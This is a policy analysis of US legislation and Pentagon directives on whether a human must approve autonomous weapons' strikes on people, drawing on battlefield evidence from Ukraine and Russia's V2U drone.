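The gaps in Gillibrand's bill are in its definition of semi-autonomous. An operator may select a "specific target group", but the bill does not define how specific the group has to be. The HALO Act is better on this point because it limits the term to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes general classes of target. Gillibrand's definition also includes missiles that lock on after launch, provided that the user's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. That may be good enough for a tank alone in a field, but if the target is one of twenty people running away, the missile could easily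 lock onto the wrong person.

In another respect Gillibrand's bill goes well beyond a confirmation rule, because it covers objects too. Supervised weapons could attack objects without approval when defending a particular base, ship or vehicle with people in it. An autonomous drone that hunted enemy radars would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the weapon and its mission, and the authorisation would expire after three years. The secretary would have to explain why a weapon with a human in the loop could not carry out the mission.

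Even missile defence is less clearly exempt from the bill's restrictions than the summary from Senator Gillibrand's office suggests. One exception covers the "interception of surface-to-air missiles", which are fired at aircraft, though the drafters may have meant interception *by* such missiles. Read literally, the exceptions do not clearly cover automatic defence of a city against ballistic missiles. According to Responsible Statecraft, arms control experts and advocates welcomed this bill and another from Senate Democrats, but some warned that workarounds in the bills could make them ineffective.

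Under the HALO Act, the Pentagon would have to identify a commander for each engagement "or class of engagements" who is accountable however much AI contributed to the choice of target. That commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Schiff's office presents this as the core of the bill in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026).

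But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Taken literally, that could be a general several hundred kilometres from the farm track, who could not consider each person on it. The commander would control the use of force by setting the area, the time limit and the types of target, and the drone could then choose and attack people within those limits. Putting responsibility that high has some merit, because generals decide how many operators to train and how long each one has to look at a screen, but it does not ensure that anyone looks at the victim.

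Under a stricter provision of Schiff's bill, unmanned weapons that lose their radio link must not select and attack targets that an operator has not already selected. The drafters extended this to "general classes or specific types of targets", presumably to leave no gaps. This wording may instead create a gap, since an operator who had selected the class "enemy riflemen" before launch could claim to have complied.

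Slotkin's bill, the AI Guardrails Act, is the least specific of the four about what a person must do. It would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is close to existing Pentagon policy. The press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), describes a stronger ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". That phrase is not in the bill, and it might mean only that someone authorises the launch.

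Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its main rule for a weapon by certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it, and that the weapon is no more likely than trained operators to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". This is close to Arkin's argument that a machine only has to do as well as people under the same conditions, though the bill's standard is the commander's intent rather than the law. The Pentagon would need a documented error rate for its operators "under equivalent conditions", so it could not honestly issue the waiver without first measuring how often they make such errors, which would be worth knowing whatever one thinks of the waiver.

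### What the July bill's "or" permits

Under the House bill, the secretary must ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system "for an intentionally lethal purpose". Any one of the three is enough, and the bill defines none of them. As the terms are usually understood, approval and a human in the loop both require the weapon to wait for a person, but oversight does not. An operator who watches a countdown and can stop the drone is overseeing it, and so, arguably, is an officer who reviews the day's strikes in the evening. A commander who finds approval too slow could choose oversight and still comply, so the mention of approval adds almost nothing to the legal duty.

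Deleting "oversight" would not make the clause a confirmation rule, because it applies to a decision "to use such a system", which a commander can make at launch. The officer who sent the drone over the farmland twenty minutes before it found anyone could say that a human had approved its lethal use. To require confirmation, the clause would have to mention the person under attack.

The clause on checking targets comes closer. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". If software marked a house as a command post on the basis of phone signals, for example, someone would have to check this against other evidence, such as a patrol's sighting or an informant's report. On a strict reading, a drone that chose its own victims could not comply,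 because nobody can verify a person the weapon has not found yet. The clause covers every use of force with such a system, not only those with a lethal purpose, so it would also protect the drivers of misidentified trucks.

The wording can be read more loosely. The words "not exclusively" would allow an analyst's note that AI had mostly written. It is also unclear whether the condition about AI applies to the "secondary source" or only to the "data". If it applies only to the data, one AI system could check another. An operator who looks again at the video that the software has just analysed is using data that AI did not generate, but the video is hardly a second source.

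The bill gives no reason for the five-year limit. Its sponsors may have expected the software to be more trusted by then, but the check would expire on the same date even if the software had performed badly. Slotkin's waiver at least depends on a test result.

Missile defence is exempt from all of this, as is any other defence system designed to engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its armed forces. The exemption is sensible for a Patriot crew with less than a minute to act. But it depends on the system's design and not on its target, so a counter-drone gun might remain exempt after someone loaded it with a profile for human figures. "Other weapons" could also include Canning's rifle. Gillibrand's exception for local defence is narrower because it allows attacks only on "materiel targets". Her definition of that term excludes individuals, although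 it too includes weapons.

A small provision of the July bill would require the secretary to tell Congress within a year how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The answer would help settle the argument about the procedures' drawbacks.

### A supplier's refusal

While Congress was drafting legislation, a contract dispute raised the same question. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. Axios reports that tension had also grown over the military's use of AI in the raid that captured the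 Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that the company's ability to influence its own models was itself a danger to security. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court accepted this argument in September by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

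The government's "any lawful use" position is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no treaty or statute clearly requires an operator to approve each strike on a person. The principle behind it is reasonable. Elected officials, unlike a software company, answer for how the country fights, and a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier's terms will stop a system mid-battle.

Anthropic's condition on fully autonomous weapons would not have required a person to approve each strike on a person. "Fully autonomous" probably excludes a weapon whose supervisor can veto its attacks, and the Pentagon can buy from a company with fewer objections. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. Liang attributes the surge of Senate bills to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, and Slotkin introduced her bill within weeks of the break with Anthropic.

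## The United States approach: appropriate human judgment

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives a short history). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to do so.

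The directive sets a general standard for all weapons with autonomous functions and requires senior officials to approve some of them before the armed forces build or use them. It does not ban weapons that select people as targets or require an operator to approve each strike on a person.

### The standard for every weapon

Designers must ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Neither passage specifies when someone must exercise judgment, and either a commander's or an operator's judgment may suffice.

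The officer who launched the drone over the farmland could therefore claim to have met the standard. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a similar reading of the phrase by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. In Sayler's view, the directive requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, rather than manual control. In Sayler's example, someone assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

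The 2023 revision supports that reading. Reviewers must now check that a design allows appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", a phrase that was not in the 2012 text.

Other parts of the standard are more concrete. Weapons must be tested realistically against an enemy who tries to defeat them. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or ask an operator before continuing. The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous drones, but the directive does not specify what the operator must be able to see of the target, or for how long.

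Any AI in the weapon must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A drone that searches for targets beyond radio range does not meet this principle well unless it can detect such behavior and switch itself off.

The directive does not apply to mines at all, so the oldest weapon that kills people without anyone's approval falls outside it.

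### Senior review, four exemptions and a waiver

A weapon goes through senior review twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, which for most programmes starts after the preliminary design review. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

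At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to "non-targets", that the developers have a testing plan, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second, tests must have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that programmers can correct bad behaviour quickly. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete.

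None of the criteria concerns whether the weapon will attack people, and the directive does not contain the word "surrender." The review covers surrendering soldiers only through the law of war and, if the officials count them as non-targets, through the requirement to account for non-targets.

Officials approve the weapon rather than each strike. Their approval lapses if developers change the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures so much that the weapon no longer matches what was approved. For example, a counter-drone gun would need a new review if someone loaded it with a target profile for human figures.

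Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to stop urgent or massed attacks on installations with personnel, or on crewed platforms such as ships and vehicles.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
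4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

Only the first exemption covers weapons used against people, because an operator has selected the person. Any weapon that selects people itself needs senior review, even a non-lethal one such as a device that automatically fires a painful heat beam at intruders. The directive therefore separates weapons in nearly the same way as a confirmation rule, but it requires review of weapons that a confirmation rule would prohibit.

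The service that develops a weapon must first determine whether the weapon is exempt and, if it claims an exemption, document its reasons. A working group of officials can advise, but only when a service asks, and a service that interprets "semi-autonomous" broadly might never do so.

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy defense secretary for a waiver, on which the directive sets no time limit. The waiver removes the senior review, but on a plain reading it does not remove the general duty to allow human judgment, which is in a different paragraph. The 2012 version did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, although another paragraph still requires lawyers to review every weapon of this kind.

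Congress has tried to monitor these decisions without making them. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

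### Four weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the armed forces intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Three more questions cover the other exemptions. If the answer to every question is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials.

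A soldier picks out a tank, locks a homing missile onto it and fires. The missile steers itself, but the soldier has selected the target, so the answer to the chart's first question is yes and the missile goes straight to ordinary procurement. Missiles that lock on only after launch can also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics meet the condition that Gillibrand's bill repeats.

If the crew fires the same missile into a wood where there might be tanks, nobody has selected a tank, so the missile is working as an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to use it that way without specific approval. Because the hardware is the same, the classification depends on the intended use. A loitering munition that waits for an operator to select a rifleman follows the same path through the chart as the first missile, and no senior official needs to review it.

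A ship's gun that shoots down missiles selects its own targets while an officer watches and can stop it. The gun doesn't need senior review because it is supervised, attacks objects rather than people, and protects a crew from attacks that leave little time to respond. It would need that review if no officer could stop it.

If the ship has no crew, the gun qualifies under the third exemption instead, which is easier to satisfy. The second exemption is restricted to local defence against urgent or massed attacks, and the third mentions neither condition. The third might therefore cover a supervised drone that destroyed a crewed air-defence vehicle because the vehicle threatened another drone. The vehicle's crew would die without anyone having approved the attack, and the weapon would never have had a senior review. The directive gives no reason for the difference between the two exemptions.

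**A supervised sentry gun that fires at people**, which is the gun Samsung denied having built, defends a base, can be stopped by an operator, and may have to deal with a sudden rush at the fence. It fails the second question only because its targets are people. It also fails the third and fourth, so it goes to the senior officials, who may approve it. Adding a mode in which an operator selects each intruder would not avoid the review as long as the gun keeps its autonomous mode.

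Canning described a possible way around this in 2006. A rifle is materiel in the ordinary sense, so a service could describe the gun as aimed at the rifles of the people storming the fence. The directive takes its definition of materiel from a general military dictionary and has no rule for objects that someone is holding.

A drone sent to hunt any soldier in an area is an autonomous weapon. An officer might argue that it passes the first question because an operator selected a group, the enemy soldiers between the river and the road. But the glossary's definition of a specific target group, like the one in the HALO Act, requires a discrete group and excludes general classes of target. "Enemy soldiers" is a class. Limiting it to the area between the river and the road makes it smaller, but the operator still does not know who is in it, and a soldier who walks over the bridge five minutes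 after the launch joins it. Because the drone attacks people with lethal force, the answer to the remaining questions is also "no."

A group of people can be discrete, though. An operator who watches eight soldiers enter a farmhouse and approves an attack on them has probably selected a specific target group. But the glossary's examples are aircraft, tanks and naval vessels, which are comparatively easy to count and distinguish from their surroundings. If nine people run out of the farmhouse and one drops a rifle, the definition does not help the operator or the programmer decide which of them the selection still covers.

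The hunting drone might also pass its review. Its developers could limit it to a small area and one hour, and present intelligence that the civilians have left. The officials could then decide that the commander's judgment at launch was appropriate for those conditions, but the criteria would equally support the opposite decision.

### What the 2012 version had on people and lost links

The original version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was more explicit about people. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". This exception was not a ban, though it is easily read as one. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that the policy amounted to the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons.

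The old version's exclusion of humans was an exception to an exemption. A supervised sentry gun that selected people fell outside the permitted category, but three senior officials could still approve it, as they can now. The 2023 version refers to "materiel targets" instead of excluding humans, but it treats the sentry gun the same way. The change does make the policy harder to understand, because readers now have to infer how it treats people from a word about equipment.

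A more interesting omission from the 2023 version is the rule on lost communications. In 2012 the department required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if the radio link broke or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Much of the old rule's effect survives. A drone designed to choose its own targets when it loses its signal has an autonomous mode, so it cannot use the first exemption and needs senior review, as it would have in 2012. The two versions differ in how they treat accidents. If a drone loses its signal and clumsy guidance software lets it drift from the selected soldier to someone nearby, that does not make it an autonomous weapon, because nobody intended it. The old rule made such a design plainly defective, while the new version treats the problem as only one of many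 possible failures that testers have to make acceptably rare. Schiff's bill would put a version of the old rule into statute.

Other changes have mixed effects. In 2012 the tests had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. They now have to give "sufficient confidence", a weaker but more realistic standard. The limits on area and the check on risks to non-targets are new and useful. The revision also shortened "human operator" to "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less worrying than it looks.

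### Why the Pentagon wants flexible wording

Officials presented the 2023 revision as modest, and one called it "a clarification, not a major change" in the Department of Defense's own account. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said one aim was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). The new version had grown from 15 pages to 24. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought its flow chart and working group would help developers through the process, but they found no major new limits.

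The Pentagon wants to keep "appropriate" undefined. The US government explained why in a 2018 paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every case. The appropriate level, it said, varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the situation, and even between functions of one weapon. For example, forcing an operator to steer a missile by hand all the way to its target could make it less accurate and so more dangerous to civilians.

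This is a good argument against one rule for all weapons, because a rule strict enough for a guard post at a fence might keep a ship under missile attack from defending itself in time. It is a much weaker argument against a fixed rule for attacks on people. The directive already distinguishes weapons that attack people from those that attack materiel, and it contains specific exemptions for materiel. The drafters could have been as specific about people. To justify not doing so, the Pentagon would also need to argue that waiting for an operator would take too long or that jamming would make confirmation impossible.

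Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons. It still called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks, and noted that the 2023 version does not radically change the original. This criticism is consistent with the organisation's support for a treaty that includes a prohibition. Under the directive, senior officials can refuse to approve a weapon that targets people, but their successors can approve it, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

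The criticism may underestimate the review as a practical obstacle. A programme manager can avoid two rounds of approval by having an operator select the targets, so the directive probably encourages human confirmation indirectly. The strength of this incentive depends on how demanding the reviewers are, and their deliberations are not public.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

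The memorandum does not specify what the new directive should require of operators. The directive must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to supervising the system with a veto than to approving its actions beforehand. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only once, in a complaint that foreign competitors have little regard for it.

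The directive has always left the department free to approve almost any lawful weapon, so the Pentagon could move faster by shortening the reviews, without changing the wording on appropriate human judgment. It would still be reasonable to expect a looser directive. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, states that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Liang takes the "any lawful use" order of the same date to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

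Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, seems to have had that possibility in mind. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The letter is mainly about danger to American troops and their allies, as DefenseScoop (2026) also reported. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies soldiers can kill friendly troops as easily as prisoners, and the risk to friendly troops may be the more persuasive concern in Washington.

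CSIS wants the definitions to treat a whole "kill chain", the linked software and people that find a target and bring a weapon to it, as a weapon system in its own right. At present, a drone that strikes on an operator's order counts as semi-autonomous even if software found the person, ranked them against others and recommended the strike. If the whole chain counted as the weapon system, officials would have to examine the part that chooses whom to show to the operator. Just Security also argues for updating the existing definitions, but against replacing them.

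The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, and no new directive appears to have become public by early December. A revised policy could still exist, because the memorandum does not require the department to publish one and separately calls for a classified annex. Congress should know of any change, because the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days.

The department has begun reorganising without waiting for the text. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and on 2 December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo had set deadlines for establishing it.

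### What the defence bills for fiscal 2027 would fix in law

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy and approve spending levels. The fiscal 2027 version could turn parts of the directive into law, and the Pentagon could not then change those parts by itself.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill would write the existing senior review into statute and prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This ban on use goes further than the directive, whose requirement concerns design. But the bill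 does not spell out what the judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so a commander could still cite the decision to launch as that judgment.

The practical provisions that Liang lists are more important. The weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop an attack, and they would need a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would need a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

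Under the directive, an autonomous weapon needs a supervisor only if its developers want one of the exemptions for defensive systems. The Senate text seems to require that a person be able to intervene with autonomous weapons in general, which would constrain a drone that hunts people out of radio contact. However, it would give that person only a veto. A literal reading would also cause problems for ordinary missiles that nobody can recall after launch. The law's effect therefore depends largely on which weapons the final act covers and how strictly the Pentagon interprets the word "allow". The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

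Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, with an amendment that writes the directive into law, and predicts that it will effectively override Trump's memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That prediction is overstated, because the directive already lets a weapon select and engage people without an operator once senior officials have reviewed and approved it. A statute that copied the directive would preserve both that permission and the review, which the Pentagon could no longer abolish. Kelly still voted against the full bill, citing its cost.

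The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June, which would order updates to the policy on autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would also have to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including software that develops targets or recommends engagements. The directive mostly does not cover this kind of AI.

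These guidelines could matter more for confirmation than the Senate's phrase about judgment. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review because an operator is assumed to select the target. If the operator mostly accepts the software's recommendations, who is killed depends largely on the quality of those recommendations, and the House text at least addresses the software. But guidelines that the Pentagon writes for itself may be as flexible as the directive.

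Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate withdrew a motion to take up its version on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). According to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), a House vote was expected before the July recess, but there is no public sign of one. On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was still addressed to the leaders of both committees. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cited the Senate's bill for the military pay rise, which suggests that the two chambers had not yet agreed on a joint text. Congress finished the previous year's act in December, after the committees merged their versions. Negotiators can drop a provision at that stage even if a committee approved it, and the administration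 has a reason to want the Senate's review requirement removed while it is rewriting the directive.

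## The military case against mandatory confirmation

A commander who distrusts software could still oppose a rule that an operator must approve every strike on a person. Approval usually travels over a radio link, which the enemy can jam. It also takes time, during which the target may reach cover or shoot first. Each approval occupies an operator, and an outnumbered army has few to spare. The rule also binds only the side that accepts it.

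The war in Ukraine has strengthened all of these complaints. Both armies put jammers around command bunkers and artillery, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). By late 2024 jammers were also common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls attacking what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says that without AI-assisted guidance "we simply could not hit it". Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary, and adds that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

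The case against mandatory confirmation is stronger when attacks come quickly or a force is outnumbered. The Phalanx gun on American warships has an automatic mode for when more missiles are coming in than a person can track. Infantry rushing a trench could similarly overwhelm an operator who had to approve each target. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* gives the usual estimate that Ukraine has about one soldier for every three Russians. Ukraine's most common strike weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that pilots fly through video goggles, and Russian forces hunt the pilots. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company the Fourth Law sells AI vision modules for FPVs at about $70, hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

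Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for about six months in 2026, gave the boldest official version of this argument. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he told Kramer (2026) in *Enter the killer robots*, and countries that have them "will be protected". On that view, a country that insists on approving each strike gives up that protection.

### Judgment at the moment of release

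Horowitz also argues that people already exercise judgment without approving each strike. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the weapon, and both remain accountable. One example is a future missile that a pilot fires at enemy aircraft where no communications work. The missile turns on its seeker, finds a target with computer vision and attacks it, and nobody can call it back. In Horowitz's view, it differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker. Horowitz considers talk of humans "in the loop" misleading because it suggests continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons lack.

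This argument is right about ordinary weapons, and it defeats any rule that requires constant control, in which an operator can steer or recall the weapon until it strikes. Artillery and most missiles would fail such a rule. Human confirmation is much less demanding, because the weapon may finish the attack alone once an operator has approved it. The communications link has to work for only a few seconds rather than the whole flight.

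The disagreement is therefore about weapons that a commander releases before anyone has found a target, like the drone over the farmland. For ships and aircraft, the commander's judgment at launch may be enough. Horowitz gives the examples of a ship's gun, an air-to-air missile, an aircraft that hunts bombers and an autonomous tank, and expects the tank to need a lot of human oversight. Horowitz writes that it is easier to imagine proving that such weapons work against ships or planes than against individual humans, and that having them judge whether someone is a combatant is harder still.

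Someone could accept all of these arguments and still want an operator to approve strikes on people. In a Pacific war, most targets would be ships, aircraft and missiles, at least until troops landed, so a rule limited to people would hinder forces less there. The rule is harder to justify in Ukraine, where the front is full of infantry.

### Jamming after an operator has locked the target

Ukrainian crews have dealt with jamming largely by approving the target before they lose the link. In 2025 a pilot called Lipa attacked warehouses at Borysivka, a village by the Russian border, where a surveillance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team. After jammers stopped two piloted drones, Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa's navigator compared the picture with a map and agreed on the building, Lipa flipped a switch, and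 the drone dived by itself. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall, according to The New York Times, though it was unclear whether it hurt anyone.

Engineers call this terminal guidance. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that could do this from 400 metres in early versions and from 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. The company had delivered more than 50,000 by the end of that year. In 2026 the technique spread to longer-range fixed-wing drones, according to Trench Art.

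An operator can also confirm a target during gaps in the jamming. In the intercepted video described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the drone loses its signal several times. The screen then shows that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm a target, and it locks on about six seconds later.

Terminal guidance seems to have raised hit rates severalfold. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. One or two drones could then achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent with the Fourth Law's modules, but he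 called the results preliminary, and the company sells the modules. Kirichenko (2025) also reports a rise to about 80 percent, but from 30 to 50 percent.

How much the software raises hit rates depends on the pilot's skill. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent. An interviewee in Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* credits the best pilots with 70 to 80 percent, so the software would help them little. These figures are estimates from people who fly, buy or sell the drones, and a hit can mean different things. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point.

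In the strikes covered by the CSIS and Azhnyuk figures, a pilot still chose the target. The figures measure what autonomy adds after approval, so they support the view that an army could require confirmation and keep most of the accuracy. They don't measure how many more enemy soldiers would die if nobody had to approve strikes, and there seems to be no public figure for that.

Early approval does not help if the drone has no link when it finds someone. A jammer's range may exceed the distance at which the drone can lock on, or the drone may be searching behind a ridge 40 kilometres away. In those cases the objection applies to confirmation itself, and the army has to give up the strike or find another way to make it. One way is for an operator to approve a picture of the target. The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from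 every angle and passed the images to a cheap attack drone, which found the car by itself. This could let operators approve strikes a hundred kilometres away or more, but it suits a parked car better than a person, who will have walked away by the time the attack drone arrives.

Fibre-optic drones avoid the radio link altogether by unreeling a cable behind them, and a crew commander quoted by the Pulitzer Center says that electronic warfare "doesn't work" on them. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) roughly estimates that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's use fibre-optic cable. The cable is heavy, so the drone carries a smaller charge and can't stay up as long. Its reach is typically 15 to 20 kilometres, though the Russians sometimes manage 25 to 30. Within that range, which covers a good deal of the infantry at the front, a pilot can choose a person, watch them and call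 off the attack until the last moment, however strong the jamming.

### Drones that choose for themselves

A confirmation rule would sacrifice a real military advantage if software could already select people well, but there is little evidence that it can. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets. That December, The New York Times reported that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, and that drones under full human control still caused most of the wounds. The Ukrainian defence ministry has since counted a tenfold increase in AI-guided strikes in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. But the ministry's large trials used a moving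 armoured vehicle as the target, and Fedorov's aides said in the spring that the technology was mostly for identifying equipment, not soldiers.

Only one known test by Ukraine was clearly aimed at people. Around mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) explains that this account comes from the manufacturer, and two months later the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still added "if confirmed". Even if the account is accurate, two deaths from ten drones would not show that the software could tell a soldier from anyone else, because anyone they met there was presumably an enemy.

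Fedorov has described a second weapon, a drone that picks its own targets with no radio connection. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that it had been tried in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but not mass produced. The interview does not specify what the drone attacked.

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms. An operator could fly the early version by hand through a mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published a description of the drone in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relayed it with the caution "if these reports are true". The physical evidence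 has become stronger since then. Ukrainian forces recovered drones with mobile network modems in June and July 2025, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Nobody could have approved a target for those later drones after launch.

A drone without a link may simply fly to a place that someone marked on a map, so the missing modem does not prove that software chose the target. CSIS reports that the V2U carries a capable Nvidia computer and a trained image-recognition network that let it find vehicles, infrastructure and "human activity". CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. However, the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months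 still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. The theory that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings is an inference, as CSIS acknowledges.

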